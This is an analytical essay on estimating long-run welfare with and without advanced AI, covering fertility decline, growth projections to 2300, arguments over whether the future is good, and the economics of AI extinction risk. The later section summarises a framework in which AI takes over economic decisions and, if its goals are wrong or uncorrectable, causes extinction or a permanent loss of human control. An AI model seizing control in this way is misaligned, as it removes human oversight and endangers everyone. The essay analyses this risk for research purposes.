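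The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026. (The usual replacement level of 2.1 births per woman is for countries with low mortality, and the world as a whole needs slightly more.) Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reprints their abstract. They separated a common worldwide trend from each country's own trend, and found that the country's own trend was downward in 219 of 236 countries and levelling off in none. In their model, the world population peaks at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report.

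The 1% annual decline in Jones's example is faster than any decline before 2100 in the UN's scenarios. Even in the low scenario, the population falls by only about 0.5% a year after its peak. But if the whole world had the current fertility of the US or western Europe, about 1.55 children per woman, the population would eventually shrink by roughly 1% a year, assuming 30 years between generations.

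One reply to the prediction of stagnation is that the number of researchers can grow while the population shrinks. Jones calls this "finding new Einsteins". Many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, never had the chance to become inventors. With γ at one third, permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise income by about a quarter, and doubling income would take eight times as many researchers. The gain would be substantial by 2100, but it can't support growth for centuries.

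Governments could also try to raise fertility. In Jones's model, a society that adopts the best policy early enough can keep both income and population growing indefinitely. If it waits too long while the population shrinks, even the best policy from then on leads to stagnation.

Fertility might also recover without help. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* distinguishes the birth rate in a single year from the number of children each generation of women eventually has. The yearly rate drops when women have children later, even if they have as many in the end. Part of a fall in that rate can therefore be temporary, but delay alone can't explain a decline that continues for generations. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to replacement.

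Groups with many children could also become a larger share of the population. Suppose such a group makes up 0.1% of the world and grows by 3% a year while everyone else shrinks by 1%. If its descendants kept the same habits, it would reach half the population after about 175 years. That would be too late to matter by 2100 but could reverse the decline well before 2300.

In the model by Benzell and colleagues, output per worker grows by 2.1% a year under both the UN's 2017 projections and its lower 2024 ones. This result can't test Jones's theory, because the modellers set productivity growth for each region themselves, and it doesn't depend on the number of researchers. The model is more useful for studying other effects of a smaller, older population. World output in 2100 is 10% lower with the 2024 projections, and a third lower with the UN's low-fertility scenario. The average tax rate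 on income rises from 31% to 41%, largely to pay for pensions.

The population path also affects an estimate directly, through N(t). A programme that raises everyone's income by 0.01% produces 31% less benefit in 2100 if there are 7.0 billion people instead of 10.2 billion. For the rest of this century, this direct effect is larger than the effect of population through income growth.

### Official projections to 2300

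Climate economists have done most of the official work on the distant future, because carbon dioxide emitted now will do harm for centuries. The US government used their projections to calculate the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm from one more tonne of emissions.

In 2010 a government working group extended five scenarios from 2100 to 2300. It assumed that growth in income per person would fall in a straight line to zero in 2300, and that population growth would reach zero in 2200. If income growth starts at 2% in 2100, people in 2300 are about 7 times as rich as in 2100, compared with 52 times if growth stays at 2%. If welfare is measured as the logarithm of income, the slowdown halves the increase in welfare.

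The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate instead used thousands of possible paths for income, population and emissions from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The income paths come from a statistical model by Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson, based on more than a century of data from over 100 countries. The institute then reweighted these paths to reflect the views of a panel of growth experts. The population paths extend the UN's methods and range from roughly 2 billion to more than 20 billion people in 2300.

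Neither set of projections separates futures with advanced AI from those without it. The 2010 rule does not allow for AI speeding up growth. The 2023 projections allow for slow changes in growth like those in the historical data. The experts could also take AI into account, but the results don't show how much weight they gave it. If an estimate uses these paths for the no-AI branch, the fastest ones may therefore include some AI-driven growth. The slowest paths should also get more weight in that branch than in the original projections.

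### Adjusting the trend for a world without AI

Catastrophes, lasting bans on AI development and a general slowdown in science all make advanced AI less likely to arrive before 2100, so they are more common among futures without it than among all futures. They also tend to reduce income or health.

The following example divides possible futures up to 2100 into four kinds, with illustrative weights and growth rates. The growth rates exclude anything advanced AI would add.

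| Kind of future | Probability | Chance of no AI by 2100 | Share of no-AI branch | Yearly income growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 80% | 12% | 48% | 2% |
| Science stagnates | 10% | 50% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Governments restrict AI for decades | 4% | 75% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Catastrophe | 6% | 40% | 12% | −0.5% |

Ordinary progress without AI has a probability of 0.80 × 12%, or 9.6%. The other rows add 5%, 3% and 2.4%, so q is 20%. Dividing each of the four probabilities by 20% gives the shares in the fourth column. Ordinary progress accounts for 48% of futures without AI, compared with 80% of all futures.

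Average income growth is about 1.7% a year across all futures and 1.25% in the no-AI branch. A welfare estimate should average the logarithm of income in 2100. By that measure, the no-AI branch has the same welfare as a world where everyone is 2.5 times as rich as today, compared with 4.3 times under the 2% trend. If growth is 1.3% with ordinary progress and 1% under restrictions, to allow for Jones's one-off gains, the no-AI figure falls from 2.5 to about 1.9.

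For the catastrophe row, Clancy reports forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of people within five years. The superforecasters gave medians of 4% for an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 3.6% for a natural one. The experts gave 10% and 8%. These figures overstate the chance of a pandemic that holds back AI for decades, because most pandemics of this size would not. But they leave out wars, which could also belong in this row.

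No correction is needed if AI is equally likely to fail to arrive in every kind of future. This would be roughly true if the only obstacle were a technical difficulty specific to AI, because medical and energy research could then continue as usual. Anyone who attributes most of q to such a difficulty should therefore make a smaller correction than the table's.

The correction also shrinks as q rises. Suppose the chances of no AI in the four rows were 76%, 95%, 100% and 90%, which makes q 80%. Ordinary progress would then account for 76% of the no-AI branch, and average growth there would be 1.6%, almost the same as across all futures. Someone who thinks advanced AI is unlikely this century can therefore use a general forecast for the no-AI branch with little adjustment, while someone with a q of 20% or less needs a separate forecast.

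An estimator who includes catastrophes in this way should also assume a smaller population in those futures, which the example doesn't do. The estimator should then drop any separate discount for major disruption before 2100.

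## Deciding whether continued improvement is the right default

Higher incomes and longer lives don't guarantee that the world keeps getting better. People could grow richer without becoming happier, animals could fare worse while people thrive, and a trend that holds until 2100 could end or reverse in later centuries.

The choice of default matters more for some actions than for others. If welfare is logarithmic in income, a richer future barely changes the value of a programme that raises everyone's income by 0.01%. A programme that saves lives in 2100 gains more. If income grows by 2% a year until then, each healthy year the programme adds is worth about 3.5 units of welfare instead of 2. A programme that makes human extinction less likely gets most of its value from the welfare of everyone who would live afterwards, so it would count as harmful if that welfare were negative on balance.

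### Two centuries of gains

The simplest reason to expect continued improvement is that conditions have been improving for a long time. Bostrom (2009) writes in *The Future of Humanity* that world income per person rose by about 860% during the twentieth century. Anthis (2022), whose essay *The Future Might Not Be So Great* collects arguments on both sides, also cites declines in violence, oppression, disease and poverty since the Enlightenment. Nobody knows exactly what caused this progress, so there is a case for trusting the trend more than theories about it.

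Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, and for most of that time technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. Laplace's rule of succession, the starting point for Davidson's prior on AI, gives a rough estimate of how long the recent improvement will continue. If the trend has lasted 200 years, the chance that it lasts another m years is 201/(201 + m). That is 73% for the 74 years to 2100, 42% for the period to 2300, 17% for another 1,000 years and 4% for another 5,000. The record therefore supports a forecast of continued improvement to 2100 but gives almost no support for one to the year 7000. The rule ignores everything we know about the causes of progress, and improvement could also end in a comfortable, stable world.

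The record of progress also has a selection problem, because only a civilisation that has survived can look back on its history. If every century carried a 30% chance of total ruin, any survivors would still see a past without it, so past success is weak evidence that the risk is low. The risk may also have grown, since the same progress produced nuclear weapons and climate change.

Moral progress is harder to measure than income because people judge the past by the values they hold now. Anthis points out that many people in earlier centuries would have disliked how morality changed after their deaths. Some of these changes also had practical causes and might not last if the incentives changed. Extending rights, for example, increased the supply of labour. Verdoux (2009) argues in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* that historical progress is an illusion. This claim is hard to reconcile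 with the fall in child deaths, which is a gain on almost any set of values.

### Income and life satisfaction

The Easterlin paradox is that richer people tend to report being happier than poorer people at any given time, but a country's average happiness often doesn't rise as the country grows richer. Anthis cites the US General Social Survey, which shows little change in happiness since 1972 apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. At 2% annual growth, incomes rise 2.7-fold in 50 years. On Clancy's scale, that should raise the value of a healthy year by about 1, which is half its value today.

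Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. People may compare themselves with their neighbours, so that a rise in everyone's income leaves them no happier, or they may get used to having more. In either case, the logarithmic scale overstates the benefit of growth in rich countries. But the answers may also have changed meaning. Someone who reports being "pretty happy" today may have a better life than someone who gave the same answer in 1972, if both were judging by what was normal at the time. And a survey with a few fixed answers can't keep recording rising happiness for centuries, however good life becomes.

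Even if satisfaction is flat, much of the case for improvement remains. People who live ten years longer at the same level of happiness gain ten good years. Evidence from the US also shows little about people who would spend extra income on food or medicine. Anthis adds that people may get better at turning resources into happiness, and that a flat level of happiness can still be well above zero.

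An estimator can handle the dispute by calculating the value three times, counting the income effect in full, at half strength and not at all. On the 2% trend, a healthy year in 2100 is worth 3.5, 2.7 or 2 respectively. The range matters most when comparing a programme that raises incomes with one that extends lives, because counting less of the income effect reduces the value of raising incomes much more.

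### More means to fix what people dislike

Growth also gives people more money and knowledge for fixing problems. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* develops this idea from the premise that people are mostly lazy rather than evil. They cause suffering when it is the easy way to get what they want, but will make a small effort to avoid it. If the most efficient solutions don't involve suffering, and technology makes suffering easier to prevent, there should be less of it in the future.

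Factory farming is the obvious test of the argument. According to the essay, the US kills about ten billion land animals a year for food. A defender of the argument can reply that this is temporary, because growing meat without an animal should eventually be cheaper than raising one. But factory farming is itself a product of modern technology, and the efficient way to produce meat has involved enormous suffering for decades. The premise about efficiency may therefore hold for only some technologies. The conclusion also needs an extra step, since a world with less suffering than today's isn't necessarily good on balance.

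### MacAskill's asymmetry

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a broader argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book that defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People sometimes produce good things because they are good, but rarely produce bad things because they are bad.
2. As people gain resources and technology, the future depends more on what they are aiming for.
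3. A future close to the best possible, or "eutopia", is therefore much more likely than one close to the worst, or "anti-eutopia".
4. The worst future would be more bad than the best would be good, but the difference in likelihood matters more.
5. The expected value of the future is therefore probably positive.

To support the first step, MacAskill says that even the worst atrocities have usually been a means to something else or a side effect. Sadists, too, may partly be seeking power or status.

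In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept the first step but reject the conclusion, because harming people is easier than helping them. Almost anyone with a car could kill many people in a crowd today, but hardly anyone could save as many in a day. Living bodies and ecosystems depend on many parts working together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People who favour themselves and their families can therefore do great harm to others for small benefits, and accidents are more likely to make things worse than better.

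They also object to comparing only the extremes. Even if eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia, a moderately bad future may be the most likely. The following invented numbers show how this could make the expected value negative.

| Kind of future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the best | 5% | +100 |
| Mildly good | 35% | +5 |
| Clearly bad | 59.9% | −20 |
| Close to the worst | 0.1% | −500 |

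Eutopia is 50 times as likely as anti-eutopia here, but the expected value is about −5.7. MacAskill's third step needs a further claim about the futures in between to support his conclusion.

The ease of causing harm is weaker evidence about those futures than Persson and Savulescu suggest. Harming has always been easier than helping, yet people have been getting healthier and richer for two centuries, partly because they built institutions to prevent harm. Sudden destruction also tends to leave fewer people alive, whereas lasting misery on a large scale requires many people to survive. The ease of destruction is therefore a better reason to expect collapse or extinction than an enormous number of bad lives.

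Factory farming is a better counterexample to MacAskill's argument. It is stable, and it keeps billions of animals alive in bad conditions to produce cheap food, without anyone having to want the suffering. The asymmetry therefore gives more reason for optimism about people who can defend their own interests than about beings who can't.

### Christiano's argument from patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, gives a different reason for optimism, based on who will have influence. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper from a 2024 research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, reconstructs it in roughly this form:

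1. The people who care most about the distant future will have the most influence over it.
2. Their values are, on the whole, only modestly worse than Christiano's own, as he judges them.
3. If people with roughly his values shape the future, it will be good.
4. The future will therefore probably be good.

The first premise relies on a kind of natural selection. Patient investors end up with more wealth, people who care about the future may have more children, and people who care about government in 100 years use their political influence to shape it rather than to win today's disputes. For the second premise, Christiano guesses that a mixture of humanity's long-term values would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own, but probably not 1,000 times. He also thinks most value comes from deliberate attempts to create it, so altruists could produce most of it even with 1% of the resources.

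The Center on Long-Term Risk paper tests the first two premises with a model in which a group's share of the population rises if it spreads faster than average and falls if it spreads more slowly. If the population contains only far-sighted altruists and short-sighted people, and the altruists always spread faster, they eventually make up almost the whole population.

Adding fanatics who also care about the distant future changes the result. In one run, altruists start at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, and fanatics start at 0.2% with a growth rate of 1.8. Everyone else has a growth rate of 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics take over.

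The paper concedes that no single fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. In another run, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading fastest, but the altruists can still outnumber them because each fanatical group shrinks between its surges. The outcome depends on growth rates that nobody knows how to estimate.

Altruists could be numerous without having much influence. Fanatics may be more willing to seize power, while careful altruists may hesitate to do anything drastic because they know they could be wrong. People who don't care about the distant future can still shape it, for example when a politician reorganises a country's institutions for personal gain. And altruists who gained control could still make mistakes.

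A reader commenting on *Why might the future be good?* pointed out some further assumptions. People would have to build systems that pursue long-term goals before their own values changed much, give those systems altruistic values, and make them able to survive competition. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably cope, putting the probability above 50% but below 90%.

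This argument gives little reason to expect steady improvement in the no-AI branch. Christiano explains that patient values haven't already become dominant because parents can't copy their values into their children, and new staff gradually bring a foundation's values back towards everyone else's. He expects machine intelligence to remove that obstacle, but in the no-AI branch each generation still starts with fresh values.

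### Values and institutions that last

Gains also depend on people continuing to want them. MacAskill argues that values are often open to change at first and then become rigid, as some early Christian attitudes did for well over a thousand years. Good values that became fixed would protect later generations, but bad values could become fixed too. For example, slavery would still exist if the dominant values of the eighteenth century had become permanent.

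To avoid that, a society has to make some values permanent, such as tolerance and the freedom to argue, so that others can keep improving. Persson and Savulescu reply that a tolerant society also leaves room for movements that would end tolerance. They doubt that concern for distant generations will ever become a dominant value worldwide, and think people may need moral enhancement, possibly by biological means, before it could.

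Improvement up to 2100 doesn't require such concern. Parents want healthy children, companies want to sell better products, and patients want cures. These motives are enough to extend existing trends for some decades, as long as courts, schools and public health systems keep working. Over thousands of years, continued improvement would also require societies to avoid or recover from every major breakdown, including those caused by weapons and technologies nobody has invented yet.

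### Animals and digital minds

Most estimates of long-run value count only people. Including animals can make the total negative, and can also make it fall while human lives improve.

Suppose there are three farmed animals alive for every person, and a year of such an animal's life is worth −0.5 on a scale where a healthy human year is worth 2. The total per person is 2 − 1.5, or +0.5. If human welfare rises to 3.5 by 2100 and the number of animals per person doubles, the total is still +0.5, because the added harm to animals cancels the human gain. If an animal's year is worth −0.7 instead, the total is −0.1 today and falls to −0.7 by 2100.

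These inputs are invented, and researchers disagree about how to compare welfare between species. But anyone who leaves animals out of the estimate in effect gives them a value of zero, which also needs to be justified.

Digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences, could raise the stakes further because programs are easy to copy. It is uncertain whether such minds are possible. Anthis worries that there could be a great many small, unfamiliar minds with no political power, and that people have so far shown very little concern for minds like these. Digital minds belong mainly in the AI branch, but they could also appear in the no-AI branch if advanced AI arrives after 2100.

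Many of the arguments Anthis collects come in opposing pairs.

| Subject | Reason for optimism | Reason for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| The historical record | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a long record of harming people and animals |
| Intentions | People tend to want good things | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution | It can favour altruism | It tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
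| Beings that can suffer | They may have the power to protect themselves | They may have no such power |
| Relations between agents | Cooperation benefits everyone involved | Threats to cause suffering can also pay |

Other arguments could move the total either way. Suffering may be easier to produce than happiness, because a good life needs many things to go right. Some people also think preventing misery matters more than creating happy lives, and if preventing misery takes absolute priority, it outweighs everything else on the list.

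Anthis scores each argument by how strongly it supports a good or bad outcome from human expansion into space, then combines his own scores, or other people's, in several ways. About 30% of the totals are highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive, with hardly any highly positive. These shares depend on which scores and methods he tried, so they aren't probabilities that the future will be good or bad, and Anthis urges a great deal of scepticism about such estimates. The totals also concern a future far beyond 2100. But they show that someone who considers the main arguments systematically can easily end up without a strongly positive view.

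### Bostrom's four families of scenarios

Even if the sign is positive, slow improvement may be an unlikely path over thousands of years. Bostrom divides the very long-run future into four families of scenarios:

- Extinction, in which humanity dies out without a successor.
- Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers again and again.
- Plateau, in which technology stays near its present level, or rises somewhat and then levels off.
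- Posthumanity, in which technology or economic growth radically changes the human condition, for instance through vastly longer lives or a vastly larger population. This needn't involve changing human biology.

Bostrom thinks endless collapse and recovery is implausible because the cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that know what happened to earlier ones, without ever killing everyone. Each cycle also has some chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough, so the pattern is certain to end eventually unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough.

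A permanent plateau also needs an explanation. Bostrom sees no physical law that rules out a posthuman condition. If reaching one only requires a long series of achievable steps, the difficulty would delay it rather than prevent it permanently. People could decide to stop developing technology, but the decision would have to hold everywhere for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might itself transform human life. Still, he thinks a plateau could last longer than repeated collapse, because a very stable political system might preserve it.

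Jones argues that progress has a ceiling when the population shrinks, so even achievable steps may never be completed. This suggests a reason for a plateau that Bostrom doesn't discuss. But a shrinking population can't keep the world stable for thousands of years either. A population of 8 billion that shrinks by 1% a year falls to about 350,000 after 1,000 years. Either the decline stops, in which case research can continue, or humanity eventually disappears.

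Steady growth is even harder to sustain. At 1% a year, income rises by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 years and 4 × 10^21 in 5,000 years. Long before then, growth would have to stop or the world would have to become quite unlike ours. Slow improvement is therefore at most a temporary phase that ends in a plateau, collapse, extinction or radical change.

Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that the world stops resembling today's. The chance that it still resembles today's is then 90% after 100 years, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. Anyone who projects a world like today's for 5,000 years is assuming either a much lower yearly chance of such a change or one that falls quickly.

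The forecasts Bostrom gives show how uncertain long-run predictions are. In 2007, he extrapolated recent growth to a world economy nearly 50 times larger by 2100, which now looks too high. He also quotes the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance that humanity won't survive the next five centuries, but warns that people who see serious risks are more likely to write books about them. His argument against permanent stability doesn't depend on either figure, because even a small yearly chance of change adds up over thousands of years.

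### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates two questions that "will the future be good?" runs together. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding extinction or a similar near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be if that loss were avoided, as a fraction of the best feasible future. Ignoring any value in futures where humanity doesn't survive:

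expected value = surviving × flourishing

MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and, if we survive, a future 10% as good as the best feasible one, figures he says are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points, while making flourishing perfect would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

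In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why they expect flourishing to be low. They define the best feasible future as one so good that only 1 in 10,000 outcomes would be better, and a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value. They compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island that a ship is unlikely to hit by accident. Value may also be the product of several factors, so failing on any one of them would lose most of it. If each of five factors reached half its best level, the future would have only about 3% of the best feasible value.

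Some moral views are easier to satisfy: on a view where decent lives for everyone achieve most of what matters, many possible futures would be very good. Even if few would be, society might deliberately aim for one of them, through moral agreement or through compromise between people with different values. MacAskill himself thinks the strongest objection is that flourishing may be hard to improve, so he isn't confident that improving it deserves priority over survival.

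A future with a small fraction of the best feasible value can also be very good. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating a future with 0.01% of that value as barren. A version of today's world without its pain and injustice might score no higher. Human welfare can therefore keep rising for centuries in a future that MacAskill would score close to zero.

The formula also works if flourishing is negative, in which case making survival more likely reduces expected value. MacAskill's essays are mostly about making good futures better, but in draft work he estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. A future with 100 units of happiness and 15 of suffering has a total value of +40 if suffering counts 4 times as much and −50 if it counts 10 times as much. People who agree about the facts can therefore disagree about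 whether a future is good or bad overall because they weigh suffering differently.

### Being clueless about the sign

Some people think the evidence is too weak to show whether the long-run future is more likely to be good or bad. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty cluelessness. It is different from giving each outcome a 50% chance, because a clueless person sees no good reason to choose 50% over 40% or 70%.

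*Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, a forum essay, argues that two well-informed people could consider every argument about reducing extinction risk and still disagree, because they weigh the arguments differently. It suggests that evolution may have biased those judgments. People who felt hopeful about humanity's future may have had more children, in which case optimism would have spread whether or not it was correct. If so, optimistic intuitions are weaker evidence than they seem, though this wouldn't show that the future is bad.

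One commenter replied that such stories are easy to invent, including ones in which evolution favours pessimism, and that nobody has shown beliefs about the distant future to be heritable. Many people also feel no need to create additional happy lives, which would be surprising if evolution had strongly favoured the opposite view. Another commenter said that all reasoning requires judgment, so distrusting every judgment call would undermine everyday beliefs too.

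The objection to the evolutionary story is convincing, but most of the case for cluelessness doesn't depend on that story. Experience regularly corrects our everyday judgments, but nobody gets feedback on forecasts for the year 5000. *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, a review of the book, cites MacAskill's own example of a person in 1500 who wanted to improve today's world and would have had little idea what to do.

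The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location after one hour may be hard to predict, even though it is easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. The argument against a permanent plateau is a prediction of this kind, because it rules out one path without specifying what will replace it. But it is much easier to predict that the human condition will change radically than to predict whether the change will be good.

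An estimator can represent cluelessness with a range of probabilities. Suppose a good future is worth +1, a bad one is worth −1, and any probability of a good future from 30% to 80% seems defensible. The expected value then lies anywhere between −0.4 and +0.6. Reporting the midpoint of +0.1 would hide that the evidence doesn't determine whether the expected value is positive or negative.

### A default for each horizon

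Continued improvement is a reasonable default for human welfare until 2100. The trends have lasted much longer than the forecast period, their causes are partly understood, and ordinary self-interest helps sustain them. The estimator should use the lower growth rates and the correction for setbacks from the previous section, test how the result changes if the link between income and happiness is weaker, and report effects on animals separately.

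Estimates for 2100 to 2300 should average over continued slow growth, a plateau and a serious setback, which is easier to defend than assuming any single trend. The plateau should get substantial weight because ideas are getting harder to find and the population may shrink.

After 2300, the estimator should replace the trend with scenarios. The next table gives an example with invented weights and values, in which today's total yearly welfare is set at 1.

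| Scenario after 2300 | Weight | Yearly welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 |
| Repeated collapse | 10% | 0.3 |
| Plateau | 30% | 2 |
| Radical change | 40% | +30 if it goes well, −30 if it goes badly |

Expected yearly welfare is about 3 if radical change has a 60% chance of going well, and about −1.8 if the chance is 40%. The sign changes at roughly 47%, and the assumptions about collapse and the plateau have little effect on that threshold.

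If most of an action's benefit comes before 2300, uncertainty about this threshold is no reason to reject the estimate, unless the action also has large effects after that. If the case for the action depends mainly on effects after 2300, whoever makes the estimate should report the threshold instead of a single value, and explain what would justify believing that the true probability is above it.

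## Valuing the branch in which advanced AI arrives

Valuing the AI branch requires judging separately how good the world is once advanced AI has arrived and how much difference today's action still makes in it. One can be high while the other is low. People in an extremely rich world might live excellent lives and get nothing from a grant made in 2026, while in a poorer world the same grant might still be saving lives.

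### From abundance to extinction

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sorts possible futures by four questions. Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people? If so, does it take over the decisions that run the economy? If it does, are its goals wrong for human welfare? If its goals start out right, does the AI fail to correct them when circumstances change?

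If AI never arrives, growth continues much as it does now. If it arrives and people stay in charge, growth is faster, but slow human decisions hold it back. A takeover by AI with good, correctable goals leads to "cornucopia", with growth of perhaps 20% to 30% a year and no added risk of extinction. Any other takeover ends in extinction or a permanent loss of human control, immediately or after a delay. Even an AI that isn't hostile could cause this if it maximised a measure of consumption that leaves out fresh water, or if it stopped working after people had come to depend on it.

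Write p1 to p4 for the probability of a "yes" to each question, given the answers before it. The probability of disaster is then:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, the overall risk is about 19%. That figure includes the half of futures in which AI never arrives. In the AI branch, p1 is 100%, so the risk is 37.5%. Using a published p(doom) for the AI branch therefore understates the risk, unless its author was certain that AI would arrive.

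To compare these futures, Growiec and Prettner add up welfare over time:

W = sum over all years of (discount factor × chance that humanity has survived × u(C))

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to stay alive, and θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. Welfare is the logarithm of C and has no upper limit when θ is 1, but it cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1) when θ is above 1. Extinction reduces welfare to zero.

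They then imagine a planner who wants to maximise W and must choose between 1.75% growth without AI risk and a takeover with 30% growth. In their baseline, θ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3% a year. The planner accepts an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain, the planner accepts the takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later. If the yearly risk keeps rising with consumption, the planner never accepts the takeover.

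This comparison leaves out the middle case, in which people keep control of AI and growth rises to, say, 5%. Adding it would make the gamble even less attractive.

### How fast extra consumption loses value

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) also asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. Jones (2025) summarises the answers in slides. With logarithmic welfare, people should accept a one-off risk of up to 33% that AI kills everyone. With θ at 2 or 3, the limit falls to 2% or less.

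When θ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the one before. People who already live comfortably would therefore gain little from becoming richer, but they would still lose all their remaining years in an extinction.

The acceptable risk also depends on how far today's consumption is above the minimum. Growiec and Prettner's published results imply that it is about 47,000 times the minimum, apparently because they compare yearly consumption in dollars with a minimum of one dollar. At that ratio, with θ at 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the highest welfare consumption could give them, so even limitless wealth could justify only a tiny risk. Clancy's scale, on which a healthy year at today's income is worth 2, implies a ratio of only about 7.

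The next table repeats the calculation with other ratios, keeping the 3% discount rate and 30% growth.

| Today's consumption relative to the minimum | Acceptable risk, θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 times | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 100 times | 64% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 7 times | 78% | 24% | 7% |

Growiec and Prettner are right that the answer is very sensitive to θ, but the 0.28% shouldn't be treated as a robust limit, because a more realistic minimum raises that figure at least twentyfold with the same θ.

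A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With logarithmic welfare, cutting the rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88% in these results, because the enormous gains of later centuries then count almost in full. With θ at 1.5, the same cut lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because welfare eventually gets close to its ceiling even without AI. AI would only bring that forward, while extinction would lose the whole future.

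Longer lives change the calculation more than higher incomes do. Jones finds that if AI also halved death rates, people should accept a risk of about 25% even with θ at 3. Suppose someone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, discounts the future at 2%, and considers death from AI no worse than death from cancer. Halving their chance of death raises the discounted years of life they can expect from 22 to 31, and a 28% risk of immediate death would cancel that gain.

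For humanity as a whole, the trade-off also depends on what medicine would achieve without AI. If the same cures would arrive by 2150 anyway, AI's cures would benefit only the people who would otherwise have died before then, while extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

### What avoiding the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) moves from accepting the risk to paying to reduce it. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. In a draft of the paper, Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

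These figures give the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. If it removed a fifth of a 1% risk, the same reasoning would justify spending only 1% of GDP a year. Jones's full model allows for this and still justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, and over 20% in some. For the US, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones works.

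Jones gets these results without giving any weight to future generations. Including them in an estimate of long-run value should raise the value of reducing the risk, if their lives are expected to be good.

Growiec and Prettner arrive at far larger sums. With logarithmic welfare, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. But this is a share of consumption in the cornucopia scenario, where consumption grows by 30% a year, so the loss is equivalent to only about seven years of growth.

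### Growth above 30% a year

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop sped up growth, which took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The loop broke after about 1880 because families in richer countries had fewer children. AI that replaces human workers would restore it, because more output could pay for more AI workers.

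Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. This estimate combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. The AI branch already assumes that AI has arrived, so the relevant figure there is the chance of more than a third.

Even full automation doesn't guarantee 30% growth. If machines do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and:

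growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation rate

If people invest 30% of output, each dollar of machines produces 33 cents a year, and machines lose 5% of their value each year, output grows 5% a year. For output to grow 30% a year at the same rates of investment and depreciation, each dollar of machines would have to produce about $1.17 a year. Better technology could achieve that, but the machines would have to pay for themselves within a year.

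*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, objects that such models are fragile. If returns to capital fall even slightly as it accumulates, growth eventually fades, and if they rise slightly, output accelerates towards infinity. Defenders answer that new ideas can make up for falling returns. In a model by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, growth explodes if the exponent on capital and the return on research add up to more than 1. They put the return on research at 0.32, so an exponent just above 0.68 is enough. The essay replies that this estimate applies to research by a limited number of humans, and that the return would probably fall towards zero if the supply of AI researchers became unlimited.

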